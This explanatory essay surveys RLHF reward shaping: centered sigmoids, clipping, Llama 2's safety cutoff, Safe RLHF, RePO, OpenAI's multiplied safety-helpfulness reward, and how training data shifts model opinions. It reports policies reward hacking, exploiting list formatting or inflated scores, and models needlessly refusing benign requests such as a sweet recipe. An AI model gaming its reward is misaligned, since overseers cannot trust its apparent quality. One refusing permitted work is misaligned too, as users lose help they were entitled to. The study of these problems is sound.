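For helpfulness, they set the baseline at about the 85th percentile of 64 replies that the SFT model wrote to the same prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that". They then used PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 at several values of β. At every distance from the SFT model, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw score. The trained models produced fewer very low scores and fewer suspiciously high ones. They also relied less on tricks such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to see a therapist or lawyer.

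Both parts of the method were necessary. Centering alone made no difference, as expected from the formula, and applying the curve with a fixed baseline of zero worked less well than using the raw score.

### Comparing ceilings and curves

Fu and colleagues tested two principles, that the reward should be bounded and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. When they capped the raw score at a fixed value, as in $\min(r,5)$, lower caps raised the win rate, which supports the first principle.

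To test the second, they compared centered and uncentered curves. The centered ones did better, because a policy that starts as a copy of the SFT model has centered scores near zero, where a sigmoid is steepest. They also tried a sigmoid shifted three points to the right, which starts almost flat and then rises abruptly. With this curve, the policy learned slowly at first and began reward hacking later.

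The researchers recommend the centered sigmoid, which they call Preference as Reward. The table compares it with other methods after one pass through the training data, with β at 0.005. The win rates are against the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length. MT-Bench tests two-turn conversations and is scored out of 10.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
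| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardized by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile baseline | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Centered sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Clipping failed completely here, although a fixed ceiling had helped. A likely reason is that this clip followed the running mean, so the limit rose with the policy's scores and never stopped the policy for long.

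Rescaling by the minimum and maximum did almost as well as the sigmoid, even though it has no curve. It shrinks all score gaps by the same factor, which amounts to raising β. So much of the benefit in the table may come from smaller rewards, not from treating good and poor replies differently. The curve did matter in longer training. During a second pass through the data, the win rate fell with rescaling but not with the sigmoid.

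Fu and colleagues think the sigmoid helps mainly by making training more stable. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions erratic. GRPO has no critic, and the sigmoid helped less there. With GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, training on the raw score even ended with a slightly higher win rate, about 84% against 81% with the sigmoid. The sigmoid did little to raise the best win rate reached during training. It mainly kept the win rate high for longer, so developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

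A ceiling can also be too low. *ODIN* (2024), a study of models that learn to write longer replies to gain reward, clipped scores to between $-c$ and $c$. Some values of $c$ improved the results, but $c=1$ could hinder learning by giving good and better replies the same score. With clipping, changing the KL penalty's weight, β, made little difference.

### What a flattening curve favors

Suppose the model's replies to one user's question score from −2 to 0 relative to the baseline, and its replies to another's score from 2 to 4. With the raw score, moving from the worst reply to the best raises the reward by 2 for either user. With the log-sigmoid, it raises the reward by about 1.43 for the first user and 0.11 for the second. At β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of the better reply by 7.4 for both users. Training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by 4.2 for the first user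 and 1.1 for the second, so it improves poor replies more than replies that are already good.

Other curves set different priorities:

| Change relative to the baseline | Raw score | Cap at the baseline | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | 2 | 2 | 1.89 | 0.10 |
| −2 to 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.43 | 0.38 |
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The log-sigmoid gives the most credit for improving the worst replies. The sigmoid gives the most credit for improving replies near the baseline, and equally little for improving the worst and the best. This difference is serious if a very bad reply could hurt someone. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, the Anthropic researchers expected that penalizing bad behavior more strongly might improve a model's worst replies, which favors something like the log-sigmoid. The sigmoid did better in Fu and colleagues'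 comparison, but they measured average win rates, which could hide a few terrible replies.

The baseline also affects how many users see a minority's preferred answer. In the earlier 60/40 example, with an evenly divided reference model and β at 0.1, training on raw scores raises the majority's answer to 98% of responses. If the minority's answer scores 3 points above the baseline, the log-sigmoid puts both answers close to the ceiling, and the majority's share is only 54%. If it scores 3 points below the baseline, the majority's share is again 98%. The developer can move between these outcomes without changing β, the labelers or the reference model.

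If the reference model rarely gives the minority's answer, though, flattening leaves it rare.

A percentile baseline can also be too low. If the SFT model writes poorly in some language, its 85th-percentile reply may still be poor, yet the curve gives little extra reward for anything better. The developer can't easily set one absolute standard for all prompts, because raw scores aren't comparable between prompts. Choosing a baseline reply for each prompt by hand would avoid a low baseline, but someone would have to decide what an acceptable reply looks like.

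### Correcting an error or setting a standard?

If a ceiling only corrects for measurement error, it should be set where scores stop predicting people's judgements. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted chance of a reply beating the SFT model's reply tracked the actual win rate only up to about 0.8, or a score lead of 1.4 points. Beyond that, a higher score was weak evidence of a better reply.

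A developer could check any ceiling by asking people to compare pairs of replies that both score above it. If their choices don't follow the scores, the ceiling discards noise. If people reliably prefer the higher-scoring reply, the ceiling discards a real preference, and the developer needs another reason to keep it. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a related audit for systems that generate several replies and keep the highest-scoring one. It uses labeled outcomes to check whether the top scores still correspond to good results, and reshaping the scores doesn't change the audit's result. Reshaping scores with a curve that always rises leaves the ranking of replies unchanged, so it can't correct a reward model that ranks the wrong reply first and can only reduce what the policy gains from the mistake.

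If a developer gets a reward model that can tell excellent replies apart but keeps the old ceiling, measurement error no longer explains the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues improved a reward model in this way by scoring replies with rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria that another model checks, and refining the rubrics by asking what distinguished one excellent reply from another. On medical questions, this raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%.

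There can be technical reasons to reshape scores even when the reward model is perfect. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) imagine a reference model that gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user who values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. At β = 1, training on these values makes the model neutral only 23% of the time. Exaggerating them to 0 and 3 raises this to 69%. They prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum, the user's average satisfaction is highest when every reply below a certain threshold earns 0 and every reply above it earns the maximum. But a developer who cared less about the average than about avoiding terrible replies would have reason to score a dangerous reply lower than a merely poor one, and this rule gives both 0.

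Wang, Nagpal and colleagues justify their curve by appealing both to reward-model error and to what matters to people. They consider two replies that labelers would prefer to a good baseline 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the second reply's probability relative to the first by about ten, while training on the log-sigmoid raises it by only about 1%. They doubt that a reward model can reliably tell the two replies apart, and they argue that a person would see little difference between them. The second claim is plausible for a dinner recipe, but in medical advice the small difference could be a rare and dangerous mistake.

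Their harmlessness baseline, a refusal, is harder to defend as error correction. It treats "I can't answer that" as good enough and gives little extra credit for a reply that explains the danger or offers safer help. *Constitutional AI*, by contrast, told its human evaluators to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones. A perfectly accurate reward model could predict how many people prefer an explanation to a refusal, but the developer would still have to decide whether a refusal is good enough.

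## What does a safety cutoff decide?

A safety cutoff determines when a reply's helpfulness stops counting towards its reward. Lowering the cutoff gives full credit to more replies that are harmful, and raising it takes credit away from more replies that are harmless.

The best-documented cutoff is the one in *Llama 2*, and other developers have since tried quite different ways of trading safety against helpfulness.

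### Llama 2's rule, step by step

Meta's rule switches between a safety score, $R_s$, and a helpfulness score, $R_h$, both of which run from 0 to 1:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15\\ R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The developers then convert this number to log odds before whitening it.

*Llama 2* prints several scored replies to a user who wants jokes for a comedy roast. The replies come from a separate experiment on the amount of safety data, but we can work out the reward the rule would give each one. The table lists rewards as log odds before whitening, and whitening doesn't change their order.

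| Reply | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward if untagged | Reward if tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting joke about someone's mother | 0.05 | 0.65 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| Joke about wrinkles, with a reminder not to hurt anyone | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.7 | −1.5 |
| Declines, then offers gentler jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | −0.1 | 2.3 |
| Refuses and offers no jokes | 0.94 | 0.41 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

The joke about wrinkles gets the highest reward if the prompt is untagged, and the complete refusal gets it if the prompt is tagged. Raising the cutoff from 0.15 to 0.20 would also change which reply comes first for the untagged prompt. The reward for the joke about wrinkles would drop to −1.5, below that of the reply with the gentler jokes.

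On an untagged prompt, a reply's safety score does not affect its reward once it is above the cutoff. Two equally helpful replies with safety scores of 0.16 and 0.99 earn the same reward. Below the cutoff, or on a tagged prompt, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a lower safety score. Meta's developers give the example of a reply that explains how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up. It scores 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. Because that safety score is above the cutoff, the reward would depend on the tag: 3.9 on an untagged prompt and −1.3 on a tagged one.

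The rule can favor an unsafe reply over a refusal. One Llama 2 variant, asked to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, declined on the grounds that the topic was unprofessional. Its reply scored 0.70 for safety but only 0.04 for helpfulness, which gives a reward of −3.2 on an untagged prompt. An unsafe reply with a safety score of 0.10 would receive −2.2 on the same prompt. Training would discourage both replies, but the refusal more strongly.

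### How many unsafe replies does the cutoff catch?

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies flagged at the 0.15 cutoff were unsafe (its precision), and the cutoff caught 55% of all unsafe replies (its recall). At those rates, it would catch 550 of every 1,000 unsafe replies and miss 450. It would also flag about 68 acceptable replies, for a total of about 618 flagged.

A cutoff of 0.5 would have caught many more unsafe replies. *Llama 2* reports that 90.4% of unsafe replies scored below 0.5 in a test of the safety reward model's training method. If the final model behaved the same way, the lower cutoff missed about 350 more of every 1,000 unsafe replies. But it also wrongly flagged fewer acceptable ones.

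These figures probably don't describe the replies that the cutoff affected in training. The test set came from Meta's safety data, for which annotators wrote prompts to provoke unsafe replies. Many such prompts would be tagged, and on tagged prompts the safety score applies whatever its value. The cutoff matters only on untagged prompts, where unsafe replies are presumably much rarer.

Precision falls when unsafe replies are rare. In Meta's safety data, both replies were unsafe in 35% of comparisons and exactly one was unsafe in 18%, so about 44% of all replies were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the 1,000 unsafe replies came with about 1,270 acceptable ones, and the cutoff wrongly flagged about 5% of those. If only 1% of replies were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, the cutoff would correctly flag 550 of every 100,000 replies and wrongly flag about 5,300, so its precision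 would drop from 89% to about 9%. The safety reward model probably makes fewer mistakes on a question about gardening than on one designed to trick a chatbot, but 89% precision on adversarial prompts still doesn't show that the cutoff rarely interferes with ordinary ones.

### What trade does 0.15 imply?

Suppose the safety score were an accurate probability that a reply is safe. Flagging a reply with score $s$ is a mistake with probability $s$, and leaving it unflagged is a mistake with probability $1-s$. Let $C_{\text{flag}}$ be the cost of wrongly flagging an acceptable reply and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of missing an unsafe one. Flagging has the lower expected cost when

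$$s\,C_{\text{flag}} < (1-s)\,C_{\text{miss}}$$

At the cutoff the two sides are equal, so

$$\frac{C_{\text{flag}}}{C_{\text{miss}}} = \frac{1-0.15}{0.15} \approx 5.7$$

A cutoff of 0.15 would treat a wrongly flagged reply as about 5.7 times as bad as a missed unsafe one. A cutoff of 0.5 would treat the two mistakes as equally bad. A developer who thought a missed unsafe reply was nine times as bad as a wrongly flagged one would need a cutoff of 0.9. Any cutoff on an uncertain score implies such a ratio, a point philosophers of science have long discussed.

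Few people would accept a ratio of 5.7 to 1 in favor of unsafe replies if someone proposed it openly. But treating the ratio as Meta's policy would be unfair, because the calculation is only an illustration.

One problem is that the safety score may not be a probability. Meta's developers trained the reward model mainly to rank pairs of replies, with an extra term that taught it to separate safe replies from unsafe ones. They call the scores well calibrated, but what they checked was that average scores rose with people's ratings on a seven-point scale. A score can pass that test without 0.15 meaning a 15% chance of being safe. (The precision figure is at least compatible with that reading. If the scores were accurate probabilities, more than 85% of the replies below 0.15 would be unsafe, and on the test set 89% were.)

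Tagged prompts are a bigger problem for the calculation because they bypass the cutoff. Meta's developers gave helpfulness no separate weight on prompts where they expected danger, which is a much more cautious policy than a weighting of 5.7 to 1. The cutoff was a second check for unsafe replies to untagged prompts. A developer might reasonably accept more misses from a second check, but then most of the judgement about safety lies in deciding which prompts to tag. Meta's risk categories included medical, financial and legal advice as well as terrorism and human trafficking.

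### Limiting the average harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) replaced the cutoff with a limit in *Safe RLHF*. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harm. A reply's cost is positive if the cost model classifies it as harmful and negative if harmless. Labelers called a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

Ideally, the researchers wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible reply, they settled for a limit on the average:

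$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

Here $r$ is the helpfulness reward, $c$ is the cost, and the developer chooses $d$ to make the limit stricter or looser. To enforce the limit, training uses a combined reward, $r-\lambda c$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

With this reward, each point of harm cancels λ points of helpfulness. If λ is 2, a reply that is one point more harmful must also be two points more helpful to earn the same reward. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) call λ a "shadow price for harmfulness" in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, and use the same idea to adjust the trade-off after training. They prove that the optimal policy's average harm never rises as λ rises, so a simple search can find the right λ. If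 the policy that ignores harm already meets the limit, the right λ is zero, and the reward does not penalize harm.

The developer chooses a limit on the average cost of replies, and the penalty for harm then depends on both that limit and the training prompts. With a limit of zero, nine harmless replies with a cost of −1 leave room for one reply with a cost of 9. Adding easy prompts, to which the model already gives very safe replies, lowers the average and so reduces the penalty for harm on the difficult prompts. Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix of easy and difficult prompts before each of their three rounds of training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead, which would at least make the size of the penalty explicit.

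The average can also hide a harmful reply when all the prompts are difficult. Suppose four replies have costs of −1, −1, −1 and 2. Their average is −0.25, which meets a limit of zero even though one reply is harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their example has two replies, with costs of −10 and 5.

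The cost scale makes this worse. Dai and colleagues trained the cost model so that a reply's cost is the log odds that a labeler calls it harmful. A cost of −5 means less than a 1% chance, and a cost of −10 means about 0.005%. Lowering a reply's cost from −5 to −10 barely changes the chance of harm, yet it reduces the average cost as much as lowering another reply's cost from 5 to 0, which cuts the chance from about 99% to 50%. A policy can therefore meet the limit by making harmless replies needlessly cautious while still giving harmful ones.

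Training with Safe RLHF might also fail to meet even the average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method does not formally guarantee that the limit will be met, and adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. Even with that guarantee, safe replies could still offset harmful ones in the average.

### Penalizing each harmful reply

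Peng and colleagues' alternative, *Rectified Policy Optimization* (RePO), ignores negative costs. The combined reward becomes

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\max\big(c(x,y),\,0\big)$$

In the example with four replies, the three safe ones now contribute zero instead of −1 each, so they can't offset the fourth. Once a reply is safe, making it safer earns nothing, and training can focus on making it more helpful. The multiplier now rises whenever the policy produces a harmful reply, and it never falls.

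In theory, this is equivalent to forbidding harmful replies. In practice, Peng and colleagues cap λ to keep training under control, so a very helpful reply can still make up for a small positive cost. The penalty starts from zero and grows with the cost, without the sudden drop at Meta's cutoff.

They compared the two methods on two small language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. The table shows the average cost, the share of replies the cost model rated safe, and the share GPT-4 rated safe. GPT-4 judged replies to a different set of prompts, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the cost model's.

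| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

After Safe RLHF, the average cost for Llama 3.2-3B was well below zero, yet the same cost model rated 23% of its replies as harmful. Peng and colleagues had predicted this compensation. In another experiment, they started from a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training with the average limit made it no safer, as one would expect if λ had fallen to zero. Training with the penalty on each reply reduced the number of unsafe replies.

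RePO also raised the average helpfulness reward compared with the untrained models, by 1.01 for Alpaca-7B and 0.16 for Llama 3.2-3B, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71 and 1.20. This fits the idea that an average limit rewards needless caution, though an average reward can't show how many harmless questions each model refused. The Alpaca-7B comparison also used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already released, so training differences other than the penalty may have contributed.

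The zero point on the cost scale matters more when training penalizes each reply than when it limits the average cost. Under an average limit, a developer who disagrees with the labelers' standard can loosen or tighten it by changing $d$. Under RePO, a reply counts as harmful when its cost is above zero, and the labelers' 14 categories largely determine where zero falls. If the labelers count blunt medical advice as a risk, RePO penalizes each such reply, however safe the model's other replies are.

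### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

The methods so far add and subtract scores or switch between them. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that OpenAI used to train GPT-5, which multiplies them:

$$r = h\times s$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 for a reply that fully complies with OpenAI's written policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives.

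A reply with a safety score $s$ of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. When $s$ is between 0 and 1, greater helpfulness $h$ can make up for some loss of safety, but only in proportion. If $s$ falls from 1 to 0.8, $h$ must rise by a quarter to keep the reward the same.

Helpfulness can only partly make up for a low safety score, because $h$ can't exceed 1. If the best fully safe reply has a helpfulness of 0.6, it earns 0.6, and no reply with a safety score below 0.6 can beat it. The formula therefore has something like a cutoff, which rises with the helpfulness of the best safe reply. If the only safe reply is a bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1, a fully helpful reply needs a safety score of only just over 0.1 to beat it. Giving thoughtful refusals credit for helpfulness therefore raises the safety score that other replies need, and also encourages refusals that treat users more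 kindly.

A safe but completely useless reply earns zero, the same as instructions for a weapon, though OpenAI's credit for indirect help should make such useless replies rare. Clear violations of different severity also earn the same reward if their safety scores are both 0. In Safe RLHF and RePO, by contrast, a more harmful reply can always have a higher cost.

Like any bounded reward, the product limits how much training can suppress the worst replies. If the best safe reply earns 0.5 and a dangerous one earns 0, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 divides the reference model's odds of giving the dangerous reply rather than the safe one by $e^5$, or about 150. If the reference model gives the two equally often, the dangerous reply would still appear about 0.7% of the time. (These numbers are illustrative and not OpenAI's.) OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on examples of safe replies, so the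 reference model should already make dangerous ones much rarer.

### How well did OpenAI's method work?

OpenAI had previously trained its models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show how this could go wrong, using two requests for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, answered the one that read like a technical exercise and refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording. GPT-5 declined to give specific figures for the first request, but suggested relevant safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer.

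To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model grade the replies. The new training made replies to ambiguous, or *dual-use*, prompts safer and left safety about the same on clearly benign or malicious ones. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, where a bare refusal scores 1. The helpfulness gains on benign and dual-use prompts were small.

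Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. They compared replies to 2,000 prompts, mostly by their own judgement of what was dangerous:

| Comparison | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, new training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures also tended to be less severe. On prompts related to biological weapons, a grading model rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways, so the comparison between the two test models is better evidence of the method's effect.

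Even that comparison can't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, because the new training also used different example replies, with a third option between answering and refusing. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illegal activities to count a reply as unsafe if it would make harm materially easier, rather than because the user seemed to want advice about wrongdoing. Any of these changes could make a model more helpful. The tests are also OpenAI's own, and a higher average helpfulness score among safe replies doesn't necessarily mean a lower rate of needless refusals.

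### Who bears each kind of error?

A needless refusal usually affects the user first, who can see it and may be able to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. A harmful reply may also hurt the user, for example through bad medical advice, but the victim is often someone who never used the model, such as the recipient of a scam email it wrote. That person may never learn that a language model was involved.

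Refusals can also hurt people other than the user. One of Meta's safety test prompts comes from someone who claims to run an emergency room and asks how suicidal patients might outsmart the staff. A refusal could leave patients less protected if the claim is true, but an answer could help someone end their life if it is false. A cutoff treats both cases the same way because the reward models receive only the text.

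Needless refusals are rare on average but common for some kinds of question. Meta measured them while adding safety data to Llama 2's training. On ordinary prompts, the rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, it rose from 15% to 27%. The model refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and treated a "bomb drink" for a party as something illegal. These experiments changed the data, not the cutoff, so they don't show how many refusals the cutoff causes.

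An average refusal rate can hide frequent needless refusals for a few people, just as an average harm score can hide a few harmful replies. Someone who asks mostly about recipes and travel may never get a needless refusal, while a nurse who asks about overdoses or a security engineer who asks how attacks work may get one every week. OpenAI's approach should help these users, because it can give them general information where the old training would have led to a refusal. But it also withholds operational details from all of them, so a licensed pyrotechnician who asks for ignition figures gets a list of standards and has no way to prove that the request is legitimate.

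Speakers of languages other than English may face more of both errors. Meta tested Llama 2's safety in English and warned that the model's performance in other languages was fragile. A cutoff chosen for its precision and recall in English could flag far too much or far too little in Swahili.

Meta also applied the same cutoff to every kind of harm. By the earlier calculation, if failing to flag instructions for a weapon were 100 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless reply, the cutoff for weapons should be about 0.99. If failing to add a disclaimer to financial advice were only a fifth as bad as a wrong flag, the cutoff for financial advice should be about 0.17. A cutoff of 0.15 would be nearly right for the financial advice but far too lenient for the weapon, unless someone had already tagged the prompt.

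## How much do these settings matter beside the training data?

Meta applied its safety cutoff to scores from a reward model trained on labels from annotators who followed Meta's guidelines. If those guidelines had treated unqualified medical advice as harmless, the same cutoff of 0.15 would have flagged different replies. One could conclude that the value choices are in the guidelines and labels, and that the cutoff merely applies them.

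In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) argues that the details of the optimization algorithm determine less about a model's behavior than two earlier kinds of decision. One is which objectives the developer picks and how it ranks them when they conflict. The other is what data it collects to represent those objectives, from whom, and how it filters that data. He surveyed the public documents for six model families, including GPT, Claude and Llama, from five companies. All six shared the broad objectives of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness.

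Much of this is hard to dispute. If labelers never prefer a refusal to a scam email and the reference model never refuses to write one, no value of β will produce a model that refuses. But a survey of documents can't measure how much a setting changes behavior, and the line between objectives and optimization is blurry. Chalkidis himself counts the weighting of several training objectives as a way to rank them. By that standard, Meta's cutoff is part of the objectives. (His entry on how Meta ranked its objectives for Llama 2 cites an instruction to annotators and leaves out the cutoff.)

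### What preference data can teach

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labeled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, by the main value each expressed. That value was seeking information in about 37% of examples, knowledge in 31%, and justice or human and animal rights in only 3%. Using a classifier trained on these labels, they found a similar imbalance in two other datasets.

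Obi and colleagues classified both the preferred and the rejected replies, so their counts show what the dataset is about, but a reward model learns from the difference between the two replies in each pair. If both replies to a question about asylum take the same view of refugees' rights, the reward model learns nothing about those rights from the comparison. As with the stories about doctors, the reference model's mix of views then carries over at any β above zero.

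But if replies that support a policy win even 51% of comparisons against otherwise similar replies that oppose it, a β of 0.05 more than doubles the odds of support at the optimum. The effect of β on a model's opinions therefore depends on whether the preferred replies differ in opinion from the rejected ones, even slightly.

### Fine-tuning moves opinions first

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They assembled 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each model answered every question five times at regular points in training. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

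The experiments used four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For SFT, the researchers used one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote.

SFT changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the model got close to its peak neutrality within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised neutrality by only 0.01 but support for immigration by 0.15. These shifts matched the stances in the data. Of the WildChat conversations related to the test questions, 72% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive.

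The neutral conversations in WildChat usually weren't balanced. In a sample of 500, 62% contained refusals or near-refusals, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had already tuned GPT-3.5 with RLHF, so some of this caution may have come from OpenAI's labels and settings. In this way, the settings one developer chooses can affect the data another developer uses.

The researchers then trained the models on two standard preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, using PPO, DPO or SimPO. The models' stances mostly stayed as they were after SFT. In most pairs from both datasets, the preferred and rejected replies took nearly the same stance and differed more in style or length. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT largely establishes a model's values and that later preference training rarely changes them. They also cite a 2026 analysis of Google's Gemini models by Josh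 Engels and others that found a similar pattern for safety.

The comparison between stages somewhat favors SFT, though. The WildChat dataset used for SFT had about 256,000 training examples, while each preference dataset had about 61,000 pairs. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was 40 times as high for SFT as for PPO and SimPO, and twice as high as for DPO. Some of SFT's larger effect may come from more and bigger updates.

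"Minimal to no" drift, as the researchers put it, also undersells some of their numbers. These are the changes they report after training on UltraFeedback:

| Topic | Change in support, PPO | Change in support, DPO | Change in support, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

SimPO, which has no reference model, raised support most on all three topics. The methods differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the missing reference model. SimPO requires a fixed margin between the two replies in a pair. PPO scores fresh replies with a reward model, while the other two learn from a fixed set of pairs. DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the others. β was 0.05 for PPO, 0.1 for DPO and 2 for SimPO, and in SimPO it doesn't control how close the model stays to an earlier one.

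Measuring support alone also misses some changes in stance. On abortion, DPO reduced neutral answers more than SimPO did (0.13 compared with 0.10), but shifted them about equally to support and opposition.

### When the preference data take sides

To test whether the small effect came from the data or the algorithms, Bhatia and colleagues built a preference dataset with a deliberately wide gap in values. Another language model wrote two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supportive reply was always preferred in one version of the dataset, and the opposing reply was always preferred in the other.

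The table shows how much each method raised the probability of the stance that the data favored, starting from Llama-3-3B fine-tuned on WildChat.

| Topic | Stance favored by the data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
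| Climate change action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate change action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

Models trained with DPO took whichever side the data favored, while reversing every label made almost no difference with PPO. SimPO moved the model towards support when the data favored it, but hardly moved it towards opposition. A developer who had inspected only the dataset would have predicted the DPO results fairly well and the PPO results very badly.

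Bhatia and colleagues think the KL penalty is the likely reason PPO kept the stances from SFT. Their own appendix complicates that explanation. When they started from models fine-tuned on Alpaca, PPO with the same reported settings moved a long way. Where the data favored opposition, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and opposition to climate action by 0.42. DPO raised them by only 0.26 and 0.11. (The appendix prints identical changes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen-3-4B on every topic, so at least one set is presumably a mistake.)

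A β of 0.05 therefore didn't produce the same amount of movement in every model. One possible reason is that the WildChat models usually declined to take sides, which left PPO few opinionated replies to reinforce. The low learning rate could have contributed too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Alpaca models moved with the same learning rate.

Bhatia and colleagues also argue that DPO only partly overcomes an opposing starting point. That fits the results for immigration, where opposition rose by 0.46 without becoming the dominant stance, but not those for abortion, where DPO raised opposition by 0.90.

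### Opinions in known proportions

Real datasets rarely favor one side in every comparison. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how often the training data favored each side. They took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which the majority answer differed between two groups of Americans, divided by party, education or religion. For each pair of groups, they built eleven datasets, raising the share of examples with the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

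They trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, along five paths. The paths were SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. In the main comparison, every stage before the last used evenly split data, so most models entered the last stage without a strong lean.

Their *amplification score* compares a model's lean with that of its data. If 70% of the examples follow Democrats and the model sides with Democrats on 85% of the questions where it matches either group, the score is +15 points. Over the eight uneven mixtures that include both groups, the average score would be +25 for a model that always sided with the better-represented group and −25 for one that always split evenly.

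The next table averages their results over the nine combinations of model and type of group. Training included paraphrases of half the survey questions and none of the other half.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
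| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

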